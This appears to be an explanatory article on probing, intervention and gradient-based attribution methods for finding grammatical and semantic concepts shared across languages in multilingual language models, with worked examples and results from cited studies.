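# Probing and attribution as ways of finding shared cross-lingual concepts in language models

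## What it means for a concept to be shared between languages

A multilingual language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of text in many languages. It could learn one internal representation of a concept such as "plural" or "negation" for all its languages, or a separate one for each. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside neural networks, look for shared representations in several ways. Probing trains a classifier to predict the concept from the model's internal numbers. Attribution uses gradients to score how much each internal component affects an output. Intervention alters the internal numbers during a run and measures how the output changes.

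Grammatical number in English and French is a convenient example. English has "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are"; French has "L'homme près de la table est" and "Les hommes près de la table sont". Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, built test sentences on this pattern. To get the verb right, a model has to carry information about the subject past a second noun that may differ from it in number. A model could do this in both languages with two unconnected mechanisms, one per language. For it to use "the same" plural, something inside it has to match across the languages: the information that a classifier can extract, the components that affect the verb, or what happens when someone changes those components.

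### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, each of which adds an update to the vector at each token position. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and each layer takes it as input. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. The updates come from attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, which transform the vector at each position on its own. The model uses the final vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

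In the English example, the model predicts the verb from the position of "cabinet", so information about number has to move there from "men". Boguraev and colleagues traced this movement. In early layers their interventions worked at the subject, in middle layers at the words in between, and in late layers at the last position before the verb.

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) uses "neuron" broadly to mean a single number in an activation vector. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a concept such as plural may not have a neuron of its own. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) concluded that agreement is probably encoded in sets of neurons. This is why researchers are interested in directions. A direction is a fixed set of weights,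 one for each number in an activation, and the weighted sum measures how far the activation lies along that direction. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that one attention head in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, writes a "subject number" signal into the residual stream as a direction, and a small set of neurons in the final MLPs reads it. A "unit" is any component that a method can score, whether a neuron, an attention head, or a sparse feature. Sparse features are the directions into which a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, decomposes an activation, with only a few active at a time.

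### The concept and the language it appears in

In this literature, a concept is a property of the input or the intended output that several languages can express. In an experiment, a concept is easy to confuse with language identity, which is the language the text is in. If all the plural examples were French and all the singular ones English, a classifier for grammatical number could score perfectly by detecting French.

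One simple hypothesis is that a model adds the two kinds of information together. Write the activation for a noun as

$$h \approx h_{\text{meaning}} + s\,v_{\text{number}} + t\,v_{\text{language}}$$

where $s$ is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and $t$ depends only on the language. Going from "dog" to "dogs" would then change the activation in the same way as going from "chien" to "chiens", however far apart English and French activations lie overall.

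Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give this picture some support in *When Language Representations Interact*. They took the vectors a model uses to score each vocabulary item, subtracted each word's vector from its translation's, and averaged the differences over many word pairs to get one direction per pair of languages. Then they measured Qwen3-4B's representations of French and Spanish Wikipedia text along these directions. The two sets of text separated clearly along directions involving French or Spanish, but largely overlapped along a male-to-female direction. So language identity and at least one other concept lie along different directions. However, the analysis concerns representations tied to the model's vocabulary, and the middle layers could be arranged differently. The language directions were also not fully separate from one another, and overlapped more when the languages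 were related.

A concept may not match exactly from one language to the next. Apart from the verb "to be", English marks present-tense agreement only in the third person singular ("she walks", but "I walk" and "they walk"). *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares maps of where in a model an intervention restores the expected verb form. The English maps are most similar to those of fully conjugating languages in third-person-singular contexts, where English also needs an ending. Low similarity between two languages can therefore reflect their grammar and reveal little about whether the model reuses a mechanism where both need one. Languages can also differ in their number categories, as Arabic has a dual form for two of something. Boguraev and colleagues note that this extra category might disrupt an English number intervention applied to Arabic, and that their method would show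 weaker transfer without identifying the dual as the cause.

### Minimal pairs and interventions

To isolate a concept, researchers use minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ only in that concept, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". In French, the article changes along with the noun ("l'homme", "les hommes"), so a unit that responded only to the word "les" could be mistaken for one that represents plurality. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) points out that cross-lingual comparison is also harder because the same sentence may split into a different number of tokens in each language.

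An intervention changes an activation during a run. In patching, the researcher runs the model on one member of a minimal pair, stores an activation, and copies it into the same place while the model processes the other member. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, for instance by setting its value to zero. Steering adds a direction $v$ to the residual stream at a chosen strength $\alpha$, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. Patching need not replace a whole activation. Boguraev and colleagues swap only the part that lies along a single direction:

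$$b' = b + (s \cdot v - b \cdot v)\,v$$

Here $b$ is the original activation, $s$ is the activation from the other member of the pair, and $v$ has length 1. The part of $b$ at right angles to $v$ stays the same.

Measuring the result requires a target metric, the output quantity that the researcher wants to explain. For the English plural sentence a natural choice is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". The indirect effect of a unit is the change in the target metric when the researcher replaces that unit's value with its value on the contrasting input:

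$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}};\ a \leftarrow a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

In this formula $m$ is the target metric, $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the plural sentence, and $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the unit's value on the singular one. If "are" leads "is" by 3 on the plural sentence, and the lead drops to 1 when one attention head's output comes from the singular run, the head's indirect effect is −2. Some researchers copy in the opposite direction and measure how much of the correct answer returns, which flips the sign. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, defines the quantity this way.

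An indirect effect of zero means that replacing a particular unit alone, on a particular input, leaves the chosen metric unchanged. The unit may still hold information about number. A large effect also needs careful interpretation, because an intervention can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

### Three senses of "shared"

A claim that English and French share "plural" can mean three different things. *Transferable readout* means that a probe, here a classifier trained to tell plural from singular on English activations, also works on French ones without retraining. *Common units* means that a method for ranking units selects the same ones in both languages. *Common causal role* means that the same edit has the same effect in both languages, so an edit that turns "are" into "is" also turns "sont" into "est". The three may well occur together, but imaginary models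 with very few units are enough to show that each can hold without the others.

A probe trained on one language can work on another even if no unit affects the model's output in both. Suppose a model has a unit that is +1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones in both English and French, but no later layer reads it. The English verb depends on a unit E, which stays at zero in French, and the French verb on a unit F, which stays at zero in English. A probe trained on English will put weight on the unread unit and classify French correctly. Ranking units by indirect effect, however, selects E for English and F for French, and editing E does not change the French verb. Real models may contain milder versions of this. Brinkmann and colleagues observed anecdotally that some features with a strong effect on a probe lacked a similar effect on the text the model generated.

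The same unit can matter in both languages even when probes and edits do not transfer between them, if the sign of its encoding reverses. For example, a unit could have the value +1 for English plurals and −1 for French plurals, with the values swapped for singulars. A higher value could favour "are" over "is" in English but "est" over "sont" in French. Only verbs in the sentence's own language are likely candidates, so the model would always choose the right form. Replacing the unit's value in a plural sentence with its value from the matching singular sentence would lower the target metric, plural verb minus singular verb, from +1 to −1 in both languages. The indirect effect would be −2 in each, and the unit would rank first in both. Yet a probe trained on English would label every French plural as singular, and raising the unit's value would push English verbs towards the plural and French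 verbs towards the singular.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* compares the top 30 neurons for each agreement structure in each language and finds that overlap is most prominent between English and French, which share much vocabulary and some word order. The overlap was generally greater in models that predict the next word than in models that fill in masked words. Such overlap is evidence that the languages use some of the same neurons, but it doesn't show whether a shared neuron affects the verb in the same way in both languages.

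Two languages can share only a concept's causal role. Suppose that a model represents grammatical number along a direction $v$ in English and an orthogonal direction $w$ in French. Its last layers add the two values whatever the language, and favour the plural verb when the sum is positive. English plurals have +1 along $v$ and 0 along $w$, and French plurals have the reverse. A probe trained on English uses the value along $v$, which is always zero in French, so it does no better than chance there. The indirect effect of $v$ in French is also zero, because the value along $v$ is the same in singular and plural sentences. But subtracting 2 along $v$ from a plural's activation lowers the sum from +1 to −1 in either language, changing "are" to "is" and "sont" to "est".

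There is evidence for a common causal role in real models, and its strength depends on which edit the researchers made. Ferrando and Costa-jussà flipped the number of the predicted Spanish verb by intervening with the direction they had found in English. Boguraev and colleagues found directions for number agreement in each of twelve languages, including English and French, and tested each direction in the other languages across four models. The effects were significantly larger than in control tests, one of which replaced the verbs with unrelated words such as "dog". Their swap is a stricter test than adding a fixed amount, because the replacement value comes from the other member of the French pair. The swap can succeed only if French activations differ along the English direction, so swapping along $v$ would do nothing in the imaginary model with $v$ and $w$. Transfer was stronger between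 languages with similar syntax, which suggests that sharing in this sense is a matter of degree.

### Why results from English may not carry over

Most interpretability research is on English. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025) surveyed the multilingual literature in *Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models* and found that researchers tend to apply methods developed for English or a few well-resourced languages to other languages with little or no adaptation. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes mechanistic analyses of multilingual models as particularly sparse. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, the publicly available sparse autoencoders were also trained predominantly on English data.

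Public directories of sparse features label each feature with a short description, which a language model writes after reading the texts that activate the feature most. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether features of Gemma-3-27B whose labels describe a meaning stay active when the same sentence appears in another form. The features failed to activate up to four times more often in Serbian than in an English paraphrase, and up to 1.35 times more often in Serbian Cyrillic than in Serbian Latin, although the two Serbian versions differ only in script. The labels give no indication of these failures. The fourfold figure is an upper bound, because Karne selected features that were active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence, which favored English. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this bias.

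Safety work depends on the same assumption. A monitor trained on English to detect deception from activations needs a transferable readout to work in French. An edit that suppresses a behaviour needs a common causal role to work in both languages. Marinov and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that where the representations of two languages overlap, filtering, monitoring or steering designed for one may have unintended effects in the other.

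## Probes: reading a concept from activations in several languages

To train a probe for plural number, a researcher needs sentences with each noun labeled singular or plural. Many studies take them from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in dozens of languages annotated under one grammatical scheme, so that "plural" is the same label in Finnish as in Spanish. The researcher runs the sentences through the model, saves the activations and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from them. The model's weights stay fixed.

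### Training in one language and testing in another

The researcher first has to decide which activations to use. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, probed multilingual BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in masked words in 104 languages. They trained separate probes on the input vectors and on every second layer of the model's twelve, and the sixth layer gave the best results in all seven of their training languages. A noun may consist of several tokens, so they added up its token vectors. For a property of a whole sentence, such as whether it mentions an earthquake, researchers pool over all the tokens, either by averaging the activations or taking each neuron's highest value.

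Token position matters more in models that predict the next word, because an activation there can reflect only the text up to that point. In "The men near the cabinet", the first word that shows the subject is plural is "men", while in "Les hommes près de la table" it is "Les". A researcher who probed the first token in both languages would find a difference that comes from the articles.

For a concept with two values, the usual classifier is logistic regression:

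$$p(\text{plural} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one learned weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a learned constant. The probe predicts "plural" when the score $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that give the correct labels the highest probability. For a concept with more values, such as part of speech, the weights form a matrix with one row per value, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

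The researcher then tests the English probe on new English sentences. If it fails there, its failure in French wouldn't show whether the two languages share the concept. If it passes, the researcher applies it to French activations with $w$ and $b$ unchanged, and the resulting accuracy is the probe transfer. The researcher compares this with the accuracy of a probe trained on French, which measures how much a classifier of this kind can extract from French activations.

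Shapiro and colleagues tested their probes on six further languages without retraining. The probes identified nouns fairly well in all of them, but did poorly on adjectives in Chinese and worse in Tagalog and Yoruba. Nominative case, the form that typically marks a subject, also transferred poorly. Its F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms and have a maximum of 1, ranged from 0 to 0.62, while probes trained and tested within a single language had reached 0.79 to 0.96. When the researchers trained one probe on six languages together, it scored 0.14 on Spanish nominatives, against 0.96 for the probe trained only on Spanish. The information was therefore present in each language, but a single probe could not detect it in all of them. This may be partly because the label covers different kinds of words in different languages. In the annotated texts, Spanish marks nominative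 case only on pronouns, while Turkish marks it on nouns, verbs and adjectives.

### Syntax trees in multilingual BERT

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, tested transfer on something larger than a label. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Their probe learns a matrix $B$ for which

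$$d_B(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B h_i - B h_j \rVert^2$$

comes as close as possible to the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$. The matrix maps activations into a smaller space, and allowing it more than about 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 768, brought no further gain.

They scored the probe by the percentage of links it placed correctly. One baseline linked every word to its neighbour, and another used a copy of the model that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. Across eleven languages, probes trained and tested in the same language averaged 76.8%, which was 22 points above the better baseline for each language. Probes trained on the best single other language averaged 68.5%. Probes trained on all ten others averaged 70.4%, keeping about 70% of the improvement over the baseline. The 68.5% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best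 source language after seeing the results.

Some languages had large losses that don't show in the averages. English fell from 80.1% to 65.4% with the best probe trained on another language, and Chinese, which had a baseline of 44.2%, fell from 66.3% to 51.1%. Syntax probes for this model therefore transfer across languages, but only partially.

Chi and colleagues also tested whether the probes were only carrying over word order from their training languages. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that almost always put adjectives before the noun recovered both kinds of French link about equally well, 84% and 86% on average. The researchers also subtracted the vector of each dependent word from that of the word it depends on, in the space defined by $B$. The differences formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations such as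 "subject" and "adjectival modifier", with English and French examples in the same clusters. This result is harder to explain by the training labels, which did not include these relations.

### When the whole language is displaced

A probe trained on English can also transfer poorly to French even when the two languages share a direction for the concept, because language identity may shift all French activations by a roughly constant amount. Suppose the probe gives English plurals a score of +1 and English singulars −1, and the language shift adds 3 to every French score. French plurals then score +4 and singulars +2. With a threshold of 0, the probe classifies every French example as plural and gets half of a balanced test set right, although its direction separates the two groups perfectly.

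Subtracting each language's mean activation from its activations, in both training and testing, removes the constant. This works well only if the samples from each language have similar proportions of plurals. If 90% of the French nouns are plural, the French mean lies towards the plural side, and after subtraction the plurals score only +0.2 while the singulars score −1.8, so a little noise will push many plurals across the threshold. Another remedy is to report a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as the probability that a randomly chosen plural scores higher than a randomly chosen singular. In the example, this probability is 1.

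*Cross-neutralising* (Choenni and Shutova, 2020) cites an experiment by Libovický and colleagues in which subtracting each language's mean representation made it much harder to identify the language of a text and easier to find a sentence's translation. This fits the idea that languages' representations are displaced from one another. But neither task probes for a concept like number, so the experiment supports the remedy only indirectly.

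Choenni and Shutova used the means to study typology instead. They probed multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a similar model trained on more text, for 25 typological features, such as whether a language puts a possessor before or after the noun. For each feature, every sentence in a language gets the same label. When they subtracted a language's own mean, which they call self-neutralising, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. This is expected, because a property that never varies within a language is part of that language's average. Grammatical number varies from sentence to sentence, so a probe should still detect it after the same subtraction.

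Cross-neutralising means subtracting one language's mean activation from the activations of other languages. When Choenni and Shutova subtracted the Spanish mean, probe accuracy on the order of possessor and noun dropped by an average of 50 points in languages with the same order as Spanish, and hardly changed in the rest. A similar pattern held for most features and for both models. The researchers conclude that the models encode such properties jointly across languages.

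The same result could arise without any direction shared between the languages. A linear probe might have learned to add up two separate directions, one present only in Spanish text and one only in French, because both indicate "noun first". Subtracting the Spanish mean would then lower the probe's score on French text as well. One of the paper's own observations is consistent with this. For the way languages form yes-or-no questions, the probe assigned Spanish to the wrong category, and scores then fell for the languages in that category, not for those in Spanish's true category. Choenni and Shutova interpret this as a sign that the model encodes the wrong value for Spanish, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

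### Selecting the neurons that carry a concept

A probe's weights usually spread over the whole activation, so to find out whether languages share neurons, a researcher can look for a small set of neurons that is enough to predict the concept. Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022), in *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, did this for 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories in multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R. They trained each probe on randomly chosen subsets of the activation so that it could be used with any subset. Trying every subset is impossible, so they built a set greedily for each language and category, adding the neuron that most improved the predictions at each step until they had 50 from the model's last layer. They then counted how many neurons each pair of languages had in common.

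On average about 20% of the 50 overlapped. Two random sets of 50 out of 768 neurons would have about three in common, or 6.5%. The researchers tested every pair of languages against random selection and corrected for the number of tests. The share of language pairs that passed depends heavily on the category:

| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
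| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

Categories with many possible values tended to overlap less, and related languages overlapped more. Stańczak and colleagues also report that the larger XLM-R has less overlap than the smaller one, and suggest that a small model has to reuse neurons because it has few of them. By the count of significant pairs, the larger model has less overlap for most categories but more for grammatical number and part of speech, which together make up nearly half of all the comparisons.

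Each language has its own probe, so the common neurons may include some whose weights change sign between languages. The overlap is therefore evidence that the languages share neurons, but it doesn't imply that a probe trained on one language would work on another.

*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) applied the same selection to BLOOM, an open multilingual model that predicts the next word. BLOOM's developers also released copies saved during training. In the smallest version, number and gender overlapped most, around layers 13 and 17 of 25, while case overlapped by only about 7%. The overlap dropped sharply for every category in the last layer, where a next-word model has to predict a word in a particular language. Stańczak and colleagues looked only at last layers, which would have been a poor choice for BLOOM.

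Wang and colleagues then trained each saved copy on English examples of two tasks and tested it in other languages. Transfer was better for language pairs with more overlap, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.72. Some of this correlation may reflect the general quality of the copies, since those with almost no overlap had also become worse in English.

### Single neurons as detectors

Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, treat each neuron as a concept detector instead of training a classifier. They chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy". For each sense, they collected between 100 and 1,000 English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, then machine-translated them all. A neuron's score on a sentence is its highest activation on any token.

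They grade the neuron by average precision. They sort the sentences from highest to lowest activation, calculate the fraction of sentences so far that contain the concept each time they reach one that does, and average these fractions. If there are three earthquake sentences and they rank first, second and fourth, the fractions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is about 0.92. A neuron unrelated to the concept would score roughly the proportion of sentences that contain it, which here is between 9% and 50% depending on the concept.

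Average precision depends only on how a neuron's activations rank examples within one language, so a shift in activations between languages doesn't affect it. It also accounts for sign. A neuron that ranks among the best detectors in both Spanish and Chinese must be more active in both languages when the concept is present, so it can detect the concept in either one, though the threshold may differ. Overlap between top detectors is therefore more informative than the same overlap between neuron sets from separately trained probes.

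Riemenschneider and Frank tracked these scores through the training of BLOOM's 560-million-parameter version. At step 1,000, a neuron's score in one language was a poor predictor of its score in another. By step 400,000 the correlation was much stronger, and any two languages shared about 83 of their top 500 neurons. Chance would give fewer than 25, since the model has more than 10,000 neurons. The overlap was largest in layers 10 to 17. A separate logistic regression probe for language identity did worse in much of this region than in the final layers, so the layers with the most shared neurons are roughly those where the language of the text is harder to identify from the activations.

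Testing with translated sentences can make a neuron seem more specific than it is. Sentences about earthquakes also tend to mention Japan, magnitudes and damage, and so do their translations. A neuron that responds to "news about disasters" would therefore look like an earthquake detector in every language. It would still be shared across languages, but for a broader concept than its label. Riemenschneider and Frank also tested the neurons by intervention, activating them and reading the text that the model generated.

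Riemenschneider and Frank describe steady convergence, but Wang and colleagues saw the overlap in the same 560-million-parameter model collapse at around step 600,000. Of the three versions Wang and colleagues examined, only the largest, with 1.7 billion parameters, showed a steady rise. Riemenschneider and Frank measured word senses, while Wang and colleagues measured grammatical categories. Wang and colleagues allow that the collapse could be an error in the saved files, and Riemenschneider and Frank left out two of this model's saved copies because they appeared to be corrupted.

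### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible enough probe can score well by using the activation only to identify the word and memorising whether that word is a noun or a verb. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this with a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same each time the word occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

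In ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe for part of speech reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task's random labels, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but reached 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way of regularizing probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

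*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives a reason to be careful with this measure. Its method, which extracts the property by prompting the model, reached 74.5% on random part-of-speech labels. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that control tasks assume the representation doesn't help a probe learn random labels, when an activation that clearly identifies its word makes them easier to learn.

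Selectivity is also hard to compare across languages. Shapiro and colleagues gave every probe 800 sentences, which came to about 24,000 tokens in Spanish but 8,000 in Turkish, and probes with more tokens generally memorised more. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) bases its part-of-speech control on Hewitt and Liang's method, assigning a random tag to each distinct word. Other shortcuts need different controls. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which is not about languages, the likely shortcut is a state's position in a chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Shuffling the labels within each language would similarly control for language identity in a probe trained on mixed multilingual data.

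A simpler precaution is to use different words for training and testing. Stańczak and colleagues put all forms of a word into either the training data or the test data, so a probe trained on "dog" is never tested on "dogs". Testing in a second language is a stronger precaution, because a memorised list of English nouns doesn't help with Finnish. Shapiro and colleagues make this argument for their own transfer results, except where the two languages share word parts.

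### Shared words, names and scripts

A probe can transfer well between languages because they share words. The Croatian probe did very well on Slovenian, with an F1 of 0.95 on conditional mood, but both languages mark the conditional with the word "bi", so the probe needed only to recognise that word. Names, numerals and loanwords also help probes transfer between languages with the same alphabet. The Hebrew probe's results on Arabic are lower, at most 0.56 over all features, but more informative. It did better on Arabic than any other single-language probe, and the two languages are related but use different scripts.

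One way to control for tokens shared between languages is to include pairs of languages with different scripts, and another is to drop from the test set any word whose tokens also occur in the training language. The random-layer baseline of Chi and colleagues also helps, because it keeps the word vectors but removes everything the trained layers add. In Riemenschneider and Frank's data, the best "detectors" before training are in the first layer, where only the words themselves can distinguish the sentences, but the cross-lingual overlap later develops in the middle of the model. Script still mattered there, since languages in the Latin alphabet resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. However, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related, were also very similar despite having four different scripts.

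Words that two languages share can lead a model to form shared representations during training, and removing those words from the test does not undo this. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, isolated this effect with invented languages for the board game Othello. Each move is a single token in each language, and a small model learns to predict legal moves from the moves so far. A probe trained on one language then reconstructs the board from activations in another. When the two languages had no tokens in common, the probe got 53% of the squares right, against about 96% in its own language. With one common token it got 82%, and with two it got 97%. When one of the languages used up to three tokens per move, the probe got 73% with two common tokens and 97% with four.

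A probe can't reconstruct a board of 64 squares by recognising two moves, so the common tokens must have led the model to represent the whole game in the same way across languages. The probe also transferred at 97% between two languages that had no tokens in common but each had four in common with a third. It is uncertain how far this carries over to natural languages, which have vocabularies in the tens of thousands.

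Hua and colleagues also found sharing that ordinary accuracy hides. Some probes, when applied to a second language, reconstructed the board almost perfectly but with black and white swapped. The researchers counted these as successes because a colour-flipped board holds the same information. Researchers probing for any two-valued concept should check for such reversals, because accuracy far below chance in the second language is evidence of a common direction whose sign has reversed.

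### Information the model may not use

Later layers may ignore a concept that a probe reads well. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues trained models on tasks that required a property, such as tense or the number of the subject, and on versions that did not require it. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both sets of models.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a remedy, which is to delete the information and see whether the model gets worse. They train a linear probe, remove from every activation the part that lies along the probe's direction, and train a new probe on what is left. For a two-valued concept, each round replaces $h$ with

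$$h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the altered activations to the model's output layer. Deleting anything may do damage, so they also delete an equal number of random directions for comparison. In the English version of BERT, which predicted 94% of the words correctly before any deletion, they found the following:

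| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
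| End of phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

The predictions depend heavily on part of speech but seem not to depend at all on phrase boundaries, which a probe reads with over 80% accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, though a correlation would be hard to detect with only six data points. The result for dependency labels is weak evidence because the procedure removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and random deletion did nearly as much damage.

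The finding about phrase boundaries depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict, as it could in this experiment. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 58%. Deleting information about where phrases end lowered it by about 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions, so BERT apparently makes some use of phrase boundaries when the word is masked. The deletions also remove only information that a linear probe can find at one layer, so a property that earlier layers have already used would look irrelevant. The corresponding test of a cross-lingual claim is to find the directions in English, delete them from French activations and measure how much the French predictions worsen.

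## Gradient-based attribution: scoring which units affect the output

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Attribution instead uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the model contributes to an output metric, such as how much higher the model scores "are" than "is". The gradient gives, for each number in the computation, the rate at which the metric changes when that number changes slightly.

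Researchers apply this calculation both to the words of the prompt and to the units inside the model. Attribution to input tokens might show that "men" matters much more than "cabinet" for the verb "are" in "The men near the cabinet are", but only attribution to internal units can locate a representation. "Men" and "hommes" could each get the top score in their sentences whether the model carries grammatical number from subject to verb through the same neurons in both languages or through entirely separate ones.

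### Attribution patching

Measuring indirect effects exactly takes a separate run of the model for every unit. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per position.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. Keep everything else about the plural sentence fixed, and let $m(a)$ be the target metric as a function of one unit's value $a$. Close to the unit's actual value, the function is roughly a straight line:

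$$m(a_{\text{patch}}) \approx m(a_{\text{clean}}) + (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

Subtracting $m(a_{\text{clean}})$ from both sides leaves the indirect effect on the left and its estimate on the right:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) \approx (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

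If a neuron has the value 2 in the plural sentence and 0.5 in the singular one, and the slope is 0.4, the estimate is (0.5 − 2) × 0.4 = −0.6, so copying in the singular value should lower the lead of "are" over "is" by about 0.6. For a unit that consists of several numbers, such as the output of an attention head, the researcher multiplies each difference by its slope and adds the products. The same formula works for sparse features, and Brinkmann and colleagues apply it to them.

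Two forward passes, one per sentence, give all the differences, and one backward pass from the metric gives all the slopes. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, however many units there are. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda estimates that exact patching would take about 30,000 times as much compute as this method to score every attention head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt.

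The difference in the formula is useful for cross-lingual work because it filters out units that represent only language identity, even if the French verb depends on them. A unit that is equally active in all French text has the same value for both members of a minimal pair such as "L'homme" and "Les hommes", so its score is zero.

Researchers usually average the scores over many sentence pairs. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, because a unit that raises the metric on some pairs and lowers it on others could otherwise have an average score near zero.

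### Saturation and integrated gradients

The straight-line estimate fails when a unit's effect has levelled off. Suppose that the lead of "are" over "is" depends on a unit's value as

$$m(a) = 3 \cdot \min(a, 1)$$

so the lead rises until $a$ reaches 1 and then stays at 3. The unit has the value 4 in the plural sentence and 0 in the singular one. Replacing 4 with 0 lowers the lead from 3 to 0, an indirect effect of −3. But at 4 the slope is zero, so attribution patching gives (0 − 4) × 0 = 0 and the unit appears irrelevant. A researcher who worked in the other direction, copying the plural value into the singular sentence, would find a slope of 3 and an estimate of (4 − 0) × 3 = 12, when the true effect is 3.

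Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the slope over the whole path between the two values:

$$\mathrm{IG}(a) = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})} d\alpha$$

On the way from 4 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first three quarters of the path and 3 for the last quarter, so it averages 0.75. Multiplying the change of −4 by this average gives a score of −3, which is the true effect. In practice, researchers take the slope at a limited number of points. Four are enough here, because the slopes at 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0, 0, 0 and 3, which also average 0.75.

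The score is exact in this example because only one unit moves. Doing this separately for every unit would be even slower than exact patching, so a faster option is to move many units, or the whole input, along the path together. If all the neurons in a layer move together, their scores add up to the total change in the metric. But each neuron's score then depends on how the others change along the path, so it may differ from that neuron's own indirect effect. The amount of computation also grows with the number of points on the path, since each point needs a backward pass.

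### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the value of the metric at the output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing it among the components of each layer in proportion to what they contributed. Its rules are designed to keep the total the same at every layer. Ordinary gradients do not preserve this total, and they are often noisy in deep models.

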